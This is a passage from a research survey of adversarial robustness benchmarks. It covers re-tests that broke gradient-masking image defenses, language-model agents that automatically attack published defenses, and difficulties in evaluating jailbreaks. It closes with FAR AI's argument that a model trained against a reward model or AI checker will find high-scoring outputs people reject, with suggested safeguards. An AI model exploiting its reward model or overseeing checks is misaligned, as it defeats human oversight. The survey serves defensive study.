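All three modified networks ended up scoring below the originals, which erased the claimed gains. The first and third fell short by only 61 and 41 of the 10,000 test images. The leaderboard does not flag any of the three AutoAttack scores as potentially unreliable.

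On ImageNet, a Swin-L with MeanSparse scored 62.12% under AutoAttack. In May 2026, the top model on the ImageNet leaderboard had 59.68%, which suggests that a re-test lowered the Swin-L's score too.

Bunzel's July 2026 comparison still lists MeanSparse's scores from before any re-test, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. It also lists a MeanSparse network at 87.28% on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, which should be treated with the same caution.

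### A defense built on a differential equation

A 2021 defense called Stable Neural ODE lost much more. Its designers took the WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with extra photographs and added a block that solves a differential equation. The network's features z are the starting point, and they then change over time according to a learned rule h:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

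Training shapes h so that the features settle at stable resting points. Near such a point z*, a small disturbance dies away, roughly as

$$z(t) - z^* \approx e^{-\lambda t}\,\big(z(0) - z^*\big)$$

where λ is the rate of decay. If λt is 5, less than 1% of the disturbance is left. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, and numerical errors in solving the equation can then swamp it. This is probably why gradient-based attacks did badly, though an attacker can still win by pushing the features toward a different resting point.

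The model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. No plain adversarially trained network on the leaderboard reached that until 2024. The re-test used a transfer attack, which avoids the block. The testers ran APGD on the original network, whose gradients are informative, and gave the resulting images to the defended one. Together with AutoAttack, this lowered robust accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the original network's 66.56%. In this case RobustBench does flag the AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable.

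### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that could work without adversarial training. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, and more when they combined it with adversarial training. The defense has three parts:

- It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and gives them all to the network together.
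- It trains a separate classifier on each of several layers of the network.
- It combines the layers' votes with a rule called CrossMax. After adjusting the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, CrossMax gives each class its third-highest score among the layers.

The designers also pointed out that attacks on the model aimed at a class produce recognizable visual features of that class, as they do for adversarially trained networks.

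*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) reports severe gradient masking when the defense is trained with its published code. The noise makes the loss so jagged that its gradient is no use to an attacker. CrossMax makes this worse, probably because each class's score depends mainly on whichever layer currently ranks third.

They first tested the original attack itself. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. It found the example only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness. They then built a stronger attack in stages, each adding to the one before:

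| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack based on APGD gave 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, so each could be off by six or seven points, but the drop is far larger. The result also shows that recognizable attack images are poor evidence of robustness.

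The first version of the attackers' report put the defense's accuracy near zero, but Fort found that the attack had broken the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 16 levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and it could reach 160 after twenty. The attackers acknowledged the error. For the corrected results, which are in the table, they saved the attacked images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

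Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. This is still less than half the accuracy the original paper claimed.

### How much newer attacks lower plain models

Newer attacks have hardly changed the scores of plain adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AutoAttack has a known gap, because its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, out of 99 or 999. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine more carefully. If N_ℓ is the network's score for the predicted class and N_j its score for another class j, they compute

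$$s_j = \frac{N_\ell(x) - N_j(x)}{\|\nabla N_\ell(x) - \nabla N_j(x)\|_2}$$

The numerator is the lead the attacker has to overcome, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. A class that trails by 2 points and gains 4 per unit of change is 0.5 units away. One that trails by 3 but gains 10 is 0.3 units away, so it is the better target. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact L2 distance to each class. MALT computes it for the 100 highest-scoring classes and runs APGD against the nearest nine. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

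MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. It lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 networks and by 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet networks, or one to three of the 5,000 ImageNet images. RobustBench now uses MALT's results for two CIFAR-100 models, including the leader, which fell from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. The same network with MeanSparse lost 253 images under BPDA.

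This is good evidence that the nine-class limit matters little, but weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. MALT uses the same APGD search as AutoAttack, so it would share any weakness in that search. CIFAR-10 also has only nine wrong classes to target, so better targeting can add little there.

MALT's larger benefit is speed, as it took about a fifth of AutoAttack's time on ImageNet. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents an attack that also mainly saves computation. It doesn't aim at particular classes but is almost as effective as the targeted version.

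### The CIFAR-10 ranking in 2026

The re-tests changed the order of the leaderboard considerably. The table shows the top eight entries in April 2026 and the neural-ODE model, with the rank each would have if only AutoAttack counted:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Rank by AutoAttack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2 |
| 2 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 1 |
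| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 4 |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 6 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 7 |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 8 |
| 7 | Peng and colleagues' network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 68.94% | 3 |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 9 |
| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 64.20% | 5 |

MixedNUTS is an exception among the models with added components. Its own paper reports a test with an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered the model's score from 70.08% to 69.71%. Its robust accuracy is one point lower than that of the fifth-place WideResNet-70-16, and its clean accuracy is two points higher.

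The record was therefore 73.71%, and Wang still listed that model first in June 2026. No later entry or re-test appears to have changed this. Two published scores that are not on the leaderboard are higher, but past re-tests give reason to trust one more than the other. Wu and colleagues' Vision Transformer, at 74.97%, is a plain adversarially trained network and will probably lose little under new attacks. Wang's 76.4% comes from adding a gradient-obstructing layer to a finished network, much as MeanSparse did. Wang also used only a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and reports that this evaluation gives scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

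### Testing defenses with AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so researchers never run them on most defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out these attacks. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones written as exercises for students. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy.

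With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent first got 31 of the 51 published defenses to run in a usable form, then obtained gradients from 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. The attacks failed mostly because of gradient masking, where the gradient pointed in a useless direction and the agent never found a way to fix it. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Testing each defense cost at most a few dollars.

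Results improved within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and all the agents together broke 37%. These are 2025 models, so the figures are a low estimate of what agents can do now.

The benchmark's definition of success is also too coarse for checking records. To count as broken, the MeanSparse model would have to fall below 46.8%, so the re-test that removed it from first place would have counted as a failed attack. An agent that checks leaderboard entries would need to look for drops of a point or two.

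*Claudini* (2026) goes further, though its attacks target language models instead of image classifiers. Agents proposed an attack algorithm, implemented it, saw its score and tried again, without human involvement. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every new defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. Nobody appears to have published such a search against the leading CIFAR-10 models.

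## Whether the benchmark measures security

Plain adversarially trained networks have mostly kept their RobustBench scores under newer attacks. The scores therefore seem to be good estimates of accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole model and may change every color value by a few levels. Critics have argued since 2018 that few real attackers fit this description.

### What real attackers can do

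Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defenses assumed nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small budget. They then looked for real systems where an attacker would face such limits, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

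| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change nobody can notice | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
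| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row is the closest match to the benchmark. In the other rows, the attacker can make small changes but has easier options. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, and viewers don't mind. Perhaps the most common example in the papers was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

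Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the budget on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit. When they changed only the background, leaving every pixel near the digit's strokes alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. People can still read the digits in both cases. A budget large enough to allow the background changes would also allow one digit to become another, so raising accuracy within the usual limits is unlikely to stop the background attack.

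### Errors that need no attack

An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works better on models with lower clean accuracy. Most defenses of the time lowered clean accuracy, so they made models less secure by this standard.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents in a subsection of his own. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. He recommends choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. Suppose that a share p of all images comes from attackers who stay within the budget. Let c₀ be the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, which gets nothing right under attack, and let c and r be the clean and robust accuracy of a defended one. The two networks do equally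 well when

$$(1-p)\,c_0 = (1-p)\,c + p\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{c_0 - c}{c_0 - c + r}$$

With RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, the 2017 model makes fewer errors than the ordinary network only if more than about 15% of images come from attackers. For the 73.71% model, the threshold is about 1.5%. The test set attack was a serious objection to the defenses of 2018, but it is now much weaker on CIFAR-10. It is stronger on CIFAR-100, where robust training still lowers clean accuracy much more. The calculation weights all errors equally and assumes attackers who know the model, so it doesn't address the objection that real attackers would do something else.

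### Evidence from industry

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. The team included researchers at Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training set. They examined a small part of the rest and found tricks known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of the field, gives blurring, cropping and misspelling as examples.

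In the second case, Facebook's four-layer spam detector, fooling the neural network alone would achieve little. The first layers, not all of which use machine learning, block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which action triggered it.

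The third case is a 2021 contest in getting phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal might well prefer the attack that takes less time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses for machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

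This is good evidence that simple tricks are often enough. It is weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients, because an altered web page rarely shows how its maker found the alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and call for forensic methods to determine how alterations were found. The evidence also comes from phishing and spam rather than image classification in general.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes one counterexample from MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. The attackers trained a substitute for a detector made by the security company Proofpoint, so they could design adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients. Some of the catalog's cases come from security tests rather than crimes, so it is better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are common. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun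 and colleagues, 2019) mentions another counterexample, online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks, this time about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Attacks may also be getting cheaper. The language-model agents that broke published image defenses in 2025 cost at most a few dollars per defense, although they had the defense's code, which a criminal usually lacks.

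### Scores under other norms

Even an attacker who makes only small changes might measure their size differently than the benchmark does. Singh and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained only against L-infinity attacks and attacked them under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The L2 limit of 2 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or shift every color value by about 1.3 levels. The L1 limit of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 of the image's 50,176 pixels from black to white.

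| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, three attack steps | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| ResNet-50, one attack step | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S, one attack step | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 47.86% | 23.91% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.28% | 49.40% | 23.60% |
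| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The same team trained the networks in the second and third rows for the same number of epochs, and their scores on the usual test differ by only one point. The transformer is 23 points better under L2 attacks and almost 18 points better under L1 attacks. The ConvNeXt-B beats that small transformer by 20 points on the usual test but by less than two under L1. A leaderboard that uses one norm can therefore rank models misleadingly, even when the attacks all have small budgets.

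How well robustness carries over from one perturbation limit to another depends heavily on the network. For the ViT-B, the L2 score is higher than the L-infinity score. The limits also differ in difficulty, so a low L1 score might only mean that the L1 attack is harder for any network.

### Attacks unlike those in training

Kang and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each network with one trained against the attack in question. They trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes and used eight attacks. Three were the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker searches for the worst fog or snow, much as PGD searches for the worst pixel changes. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

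$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{accuracy of the tested network under } A \text{ at } \epsilon_k}{\sum_k \text{best accuracy from training against } A \text{ at } \epsilon_k}$$

If a network averages 20% accuracy under fog and training against fog gives 50%, its score is 40. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Average score on the six other attacks |
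|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit of about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against L-infinity attacks triples the score on attacks the network has never seen, so the benefit extends beyond the benchmark. That score is still less than half of what training against those attacks would give. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 8 to 16 pixel levels improves the L-infinity score but lowers the score on unseen attacks. Past some point, the network seems to specialize in the attack it trains on. These networks were ResNet-50s from 2019, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that newer designs might do better.

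*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is a larger comparison of 16 defended models under nine types of attack, including small shifts of pixel positions and changes of color, each at 20 strengths. Newer defenses had better average robustness across all the attacks, but under the worst attack for each model, all 16 did worse than random guessing. One very strong attack among the 180 is enough to produce this second result, but it still matters for security because the attacker chooses the attack.

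Zimmerli and colleagues tested their 36 vision models on six kinds of change, made without any knowledge of the models:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- patterned masks laid over the image, like those in some online tests that tell people from bots
- a second, more adjustable set of such masks
- objects pasted in from other photographs
- ordinary damage such as blur and noise
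- the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R

Zimmerli and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. The lowest average was 10.3%, for the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels and had trained on 142 million selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better. Larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times the data lowered the failure rate by 0.46 percentage points, while ten times the model size lowered it by 12.53. These estimates are rough because the 36 models differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, added images brought the largest gains in robust accuracy.

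The study also found that ResNet-50s fine-tuned on images with masks could handle masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colors. Six people with no time limit correctly classified more than 93% of images under the heaviest mask. The best of five models tested still failed on about 13% of the images that people recognized. None of the attacks searched for the worst change to a particular image, so a determined attacker would probably do more damage.

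### When a small change alters the class

The benchmark assumes that every permitted change leaves the correct label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what goes wrong when this assumption fails. A model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the class stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the class changes.

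Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, the darkness of a mark and the brightness of the background. By definition, a picture shows a bird if the mark is at least 100 and a plane if it is lower. In the dataset, every bird has a mark of 104 and a background of 200, and every plane has a mark of 96 and a background of 50. The attacker may change each number by up to 8.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Answer for a mark of 96 and a background of 200 |
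|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the mark, cutoff 100 | 100% | 0% | Plane, which is correct |
| Looks at the background, cutoff 125 | 100% | 100% | Bird, which is wrong |

In the last column, the attacker has lowered the mark on a picture of a bird by 8, so the picture now shows a plane. The tester still uses the old label, "bird", and counts "plane" as a mistake, so the classifier that follows the definition scores 0% and the one that ignores the mark scores 100%.

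Tramèr and colleagues proved that such overly invariant classifiers arise when a dataset contains a feature, like the background here, that predicts the label and is more robust than the label itself. They also demonstrated the problem on real models, including some proven to keep the same prediction when an image is changed slightly. They made changes within the proven limits that altered the class according to human labelers. Defenses against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on these images.

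The benchmark rewards a model for keeping an image's original label even when most people see the perturbed image as the new class. The human study of the record model's failures suggests that this has a real but limited effect at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A network trained to keep the old label on these "deceptive" images would score higher but classify images less like a person. The problem would probably grow with larger perturbation budgets, so raising the budget is a poor way to make the benchmark more realistic.

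### What a fixed problem is good for

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and others proposed the pixel budget as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The budget lets testers label millions of new images automatically by copying the label of the original. Gilmer and colleagues think solutions haven't carried over so far, because the best defenses train directly on the attack used in the test and don't seem to generalize to other kinds of attack.

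The main advantage of such definite rules is that anyone can refute a claim without arguing about whether the attack was fair. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported, and worried that wrong results were so common. But under vaguer rules, many of those claims might not have been refuted. The later re-tests of MeanSparse and "Ensemble everything everywhere" also depended on a fixed budget, as did the discovery that one of the attacks had exceeded it.

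Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who may make larger changes can still make the small ones, so a model that gets 73.71% of images right against changes within 8/255 can't do better when the attacker may also crop, blur or repaint the images.

However, this holds only if the second attacker knows as much as the first. Real attackers usually have more freedom to change the image and less knowledge of the model. They may do better or worse than AutoAttack, so a benchmark score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy against them. A system with a low score has to rely on keeping its model secret or on other protections.

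Security isn't the only reason to study adversarial robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that networks can be more accurate than people on normal images, yet do no better than guessing after small changes to the images, while people remain far more accurate. On this view, robust accuracy measures a kind of progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy misses, even if no one attacks the system.

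### Benefits and costs outside the benchmark

In 2021, Croce and colleagues used their collection of models to check what else changes as robust accuracy rises. They mostly analyzed L-infinity models trained on CIFAR-10.

Models with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on images with blur, noise and other ordinary damage, on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, and on similar images from another source. Part of this may come from their clean accuracy, which tended to rise with robustness. Robust accuracy also varied less between classes, as measured by the standard deviation across classes divided by the average. That ratio falls when the average rises and the spread stays the same, so it may overstate the improvement. MART was one exception, with noticeably larger differences between classes than other methods with similar robustness.

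The robust models were less well calibrated than an ordinary network. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4% for the ordinary network and 21% for the robust models, with a maximum of 70%. Most of the robust models were underconfident. Rescaling their outputs removed most of the gap.

L-infinity models were also worse than ordinary ones at recognizing images that belong to none of their classes, such as digits or textures shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Extra training data didn't fix this. Models trained for the L2 norm did about as well as ordinary ones. These weaknesses could matter as much as adversarial examples in a deployed system, because operators often have a person check low-confidence results.

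Croce and colleagues tested privacy by measuring how well an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training set. Some robust models leaked more of this information than an ordinary network, and some leaked less. The amount depended mainly on the difference between a model's accuracy on training and test images, so methods that reduce robust overfitting should also reduce the leak. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

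### Harder problems than pixel changes

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite the record on image benchmarks as a reason for pessimism about large language models. Robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though the attack and the measure of success are precisely defined. Research has meanwhile moved to language models, where neither the attack nor the measure of success is precisely defined.

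Security is harder to measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, than for image attacks. An image attack succeeds if the predicted class changes. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to judge that, which makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Pixel changes have a fixed budget, while a prompt can be any text of any length. Gradient methods find image attacks efficiently but work much less well on text, because text consists of separate words, and people still find stronger jailbreaks than programs do. Testing a defense with a weak automated attack makes it look more secure than it is, as happened with image defenses before AutoAttack.

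Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers have little hope of securing language models if they can't make progress on small, formal problems. They recommend that papers say whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a harmful attack can expose a danger even if the attack is vaguely defined, but they want scientific work to use well-defined problems like the pixel budget.

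Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that the new problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing a jailbreak could be easier than classifying images. An image classifier must label pictures of guacamole correctly while never giving that label to a cat, but a language model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define or test a rule that the model must never explain something.

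The analogy between image classifiers and language models is imperfect. Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 is still unsolved, but scores have risen a good deal since 2017. The benchmark also gives the attacker the model's weights and unlimited attempts, while a company can keep its weights secret, limit queries and filter outputs. Rando and colleagues accept that such measures protect users but warn that secrecy also keeps independent researchers from testing how well the measures work.

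## What slow progress means for adversarial training as a defense

An attacker who can change each color value in a random CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels can fool the model with 73.71% robust accuracy about 26% of the time. Attackers often have more than one image to try, and Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker who fails with one starting image may succeed with another. Robust accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't measure how much this choice helps the attacker.

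Suppose a model has robust accuracy r and the attacker has k images, picked independently at random. All k attacks fail with probability r^k, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - r^k$$

| Images to choose from | 2017 model, 44.04% | Current leader, 73.71% | Hypothetical model, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 46% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | 78% | 41% |
| 10 | over 99% | 95% | 65% |
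| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 88% |

The last column is close to the highest ceiling in the scaling-law forecasts. To limit an attacker with ten images to a 10% chance of at least one success, a model would need a robust accuracy of 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%.

Limiting the number of queries doesn't help against an attacker who has the model's weights, because the attacker can try all ten images in private and submit only one that works. An attacker who can also choose the class succeeds even more often, since robust networks are much weaker on cats than on automobiles.

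Some of these successes need no attack, because the models also make mistakes on unmodified images. Given ten such images, the leading model gets at least one wrong 48% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench. The calculation also counts any wrong label as a success. An attacker can pick the most vulnerable stop sign in a city if the goal is a crash anywhere, but is limited to the signs at one intersection if the crash must happen there.

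### The price in clean accuracy

In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The gaps in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Gap to the best | Gap to a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
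| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet | 30 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary model usually has a different design and often far more training data. The matched comparison, with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, is fairer, but for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for such a network and used a related one, or proxy, instead. For example, a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. This substitution probably understates the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where even an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%.

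On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to have the opposite effect, because of a mistake. The published gaps imply that Bunzel compared WideResNet-70-16s on CIFAR-100 with the same 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Compared with that, the leading CIFAR-100 model loses about 5.5 points of accuracy rather than 20. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is therefore better than the 17.5-point average, although it covers only ten models.

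The averages also include many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The gap between that mean and the best ordinary model of the time shrank from 25 points to 14. The current CIFAR-10 leader misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 clean test images. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 misclassifies about 400, and the best ordinary model about 50.

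### Larger training runs or new methods

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Bartoldson and colleagues, who forecast that robust accuracy will level off at or below about 90%, want better algorithms and a definition of attacks that excludes images people can't recognize. The repeated-choice calculation supports their case for new algorithms, since even a model with 90% robust accuracy would usually misclassify at least one of ten attacked images.

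The main evidence for scale is web-scale training, which raised robust accuracy on ImageNet to 71.0% with no sign of leveling off. McDonald and colleagues report a similar pattern in three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Under attacks of size 4/255, the version without adversarial training scored 0% on the VQAv2 benchmark. A version whose image encoder had brief adversarial training on ImageNet scored 23%, and one with adversarial training on web-scale data scored 61%. The last version was also trained against a perturbation budget four times as large, and its adversarial training continued while it was trained to follow instructions, so scale doesn't explain the whole difference.

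Even against a model with 71% robust accuracy at ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget, an attacker with ten images has a 97% chance of fooling it at least once. Scale would have to bring much larger gains than it has so far to make adversarial training a reliable defense.

A different kind of method might do better. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy is 86.81%, almost seven points below the leader's. The robust accuracy score comes from AutoAttack's version for randomized models, and the paper warns against comparing it directly with adversarial training. Raising the dimension of the network's oscillators from 2 to 4 increased clean accuracy to 92% but reduced robust accuracy to almost zero. Nobody appears to have tested the network with an adaptive attack,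 and several earlier defenses with scores this high did not keep them under such attacks.

### Planning for models that stay exploitable

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that AI safety should not count on anyone solving adversarial vulnerability in time. Many plans for making a powerful model safe use a second model to train or check it. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to FAR AI, this training works like an attack, because it searches for high-scoring outputs and will find some that people would reject.

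FAR AI rated this risk as high for reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. It rated the risk lower for training that only imitates people and for tools that inspect a finished model without providing a training signal.

Evidence that capability doesn't bring robustness comes from the board game Go. FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later adversary won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the 2,048 that are enough for strongly superhuman play.

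In early 2023, FAR AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. It counted the problem as solved if attackers can't practically cause a catastrophe, even if they can still cause errors. The history of cryptography offers one reason for hope. Codebreakers kept up with code makers for decades, and the cipher DES, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999. But its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has held up under heavy scrutiny.

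In the meantime, FAR AI recommends designs that still work when some of the models in them fail:

- Keep the main model from querying the models that check it, and don't train it on their results.
- Use several checks of different kinds, so that one attack is unlikely to defeat them all.
- When the main model has exploited its reward model, correct the reward model, return the main model to an earlier checkpoint and train it again.

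People can keep correcting the reward model during training, so it needs to score only the main model's current outputs, which is much easier than resisting every possible attack. FAR AI accepts that this helps but doubts that corrections will always come fast enough, especially once people can't easily judge the outputs themselves.

FAR AI also admits that image benchmarks are weak evidence for its argument, partly because they count all errors equally. In its example, if stickers on road signs can make a self-driving car circle the block repeatedly but can't make it crash, the flaw is only a nuisance.

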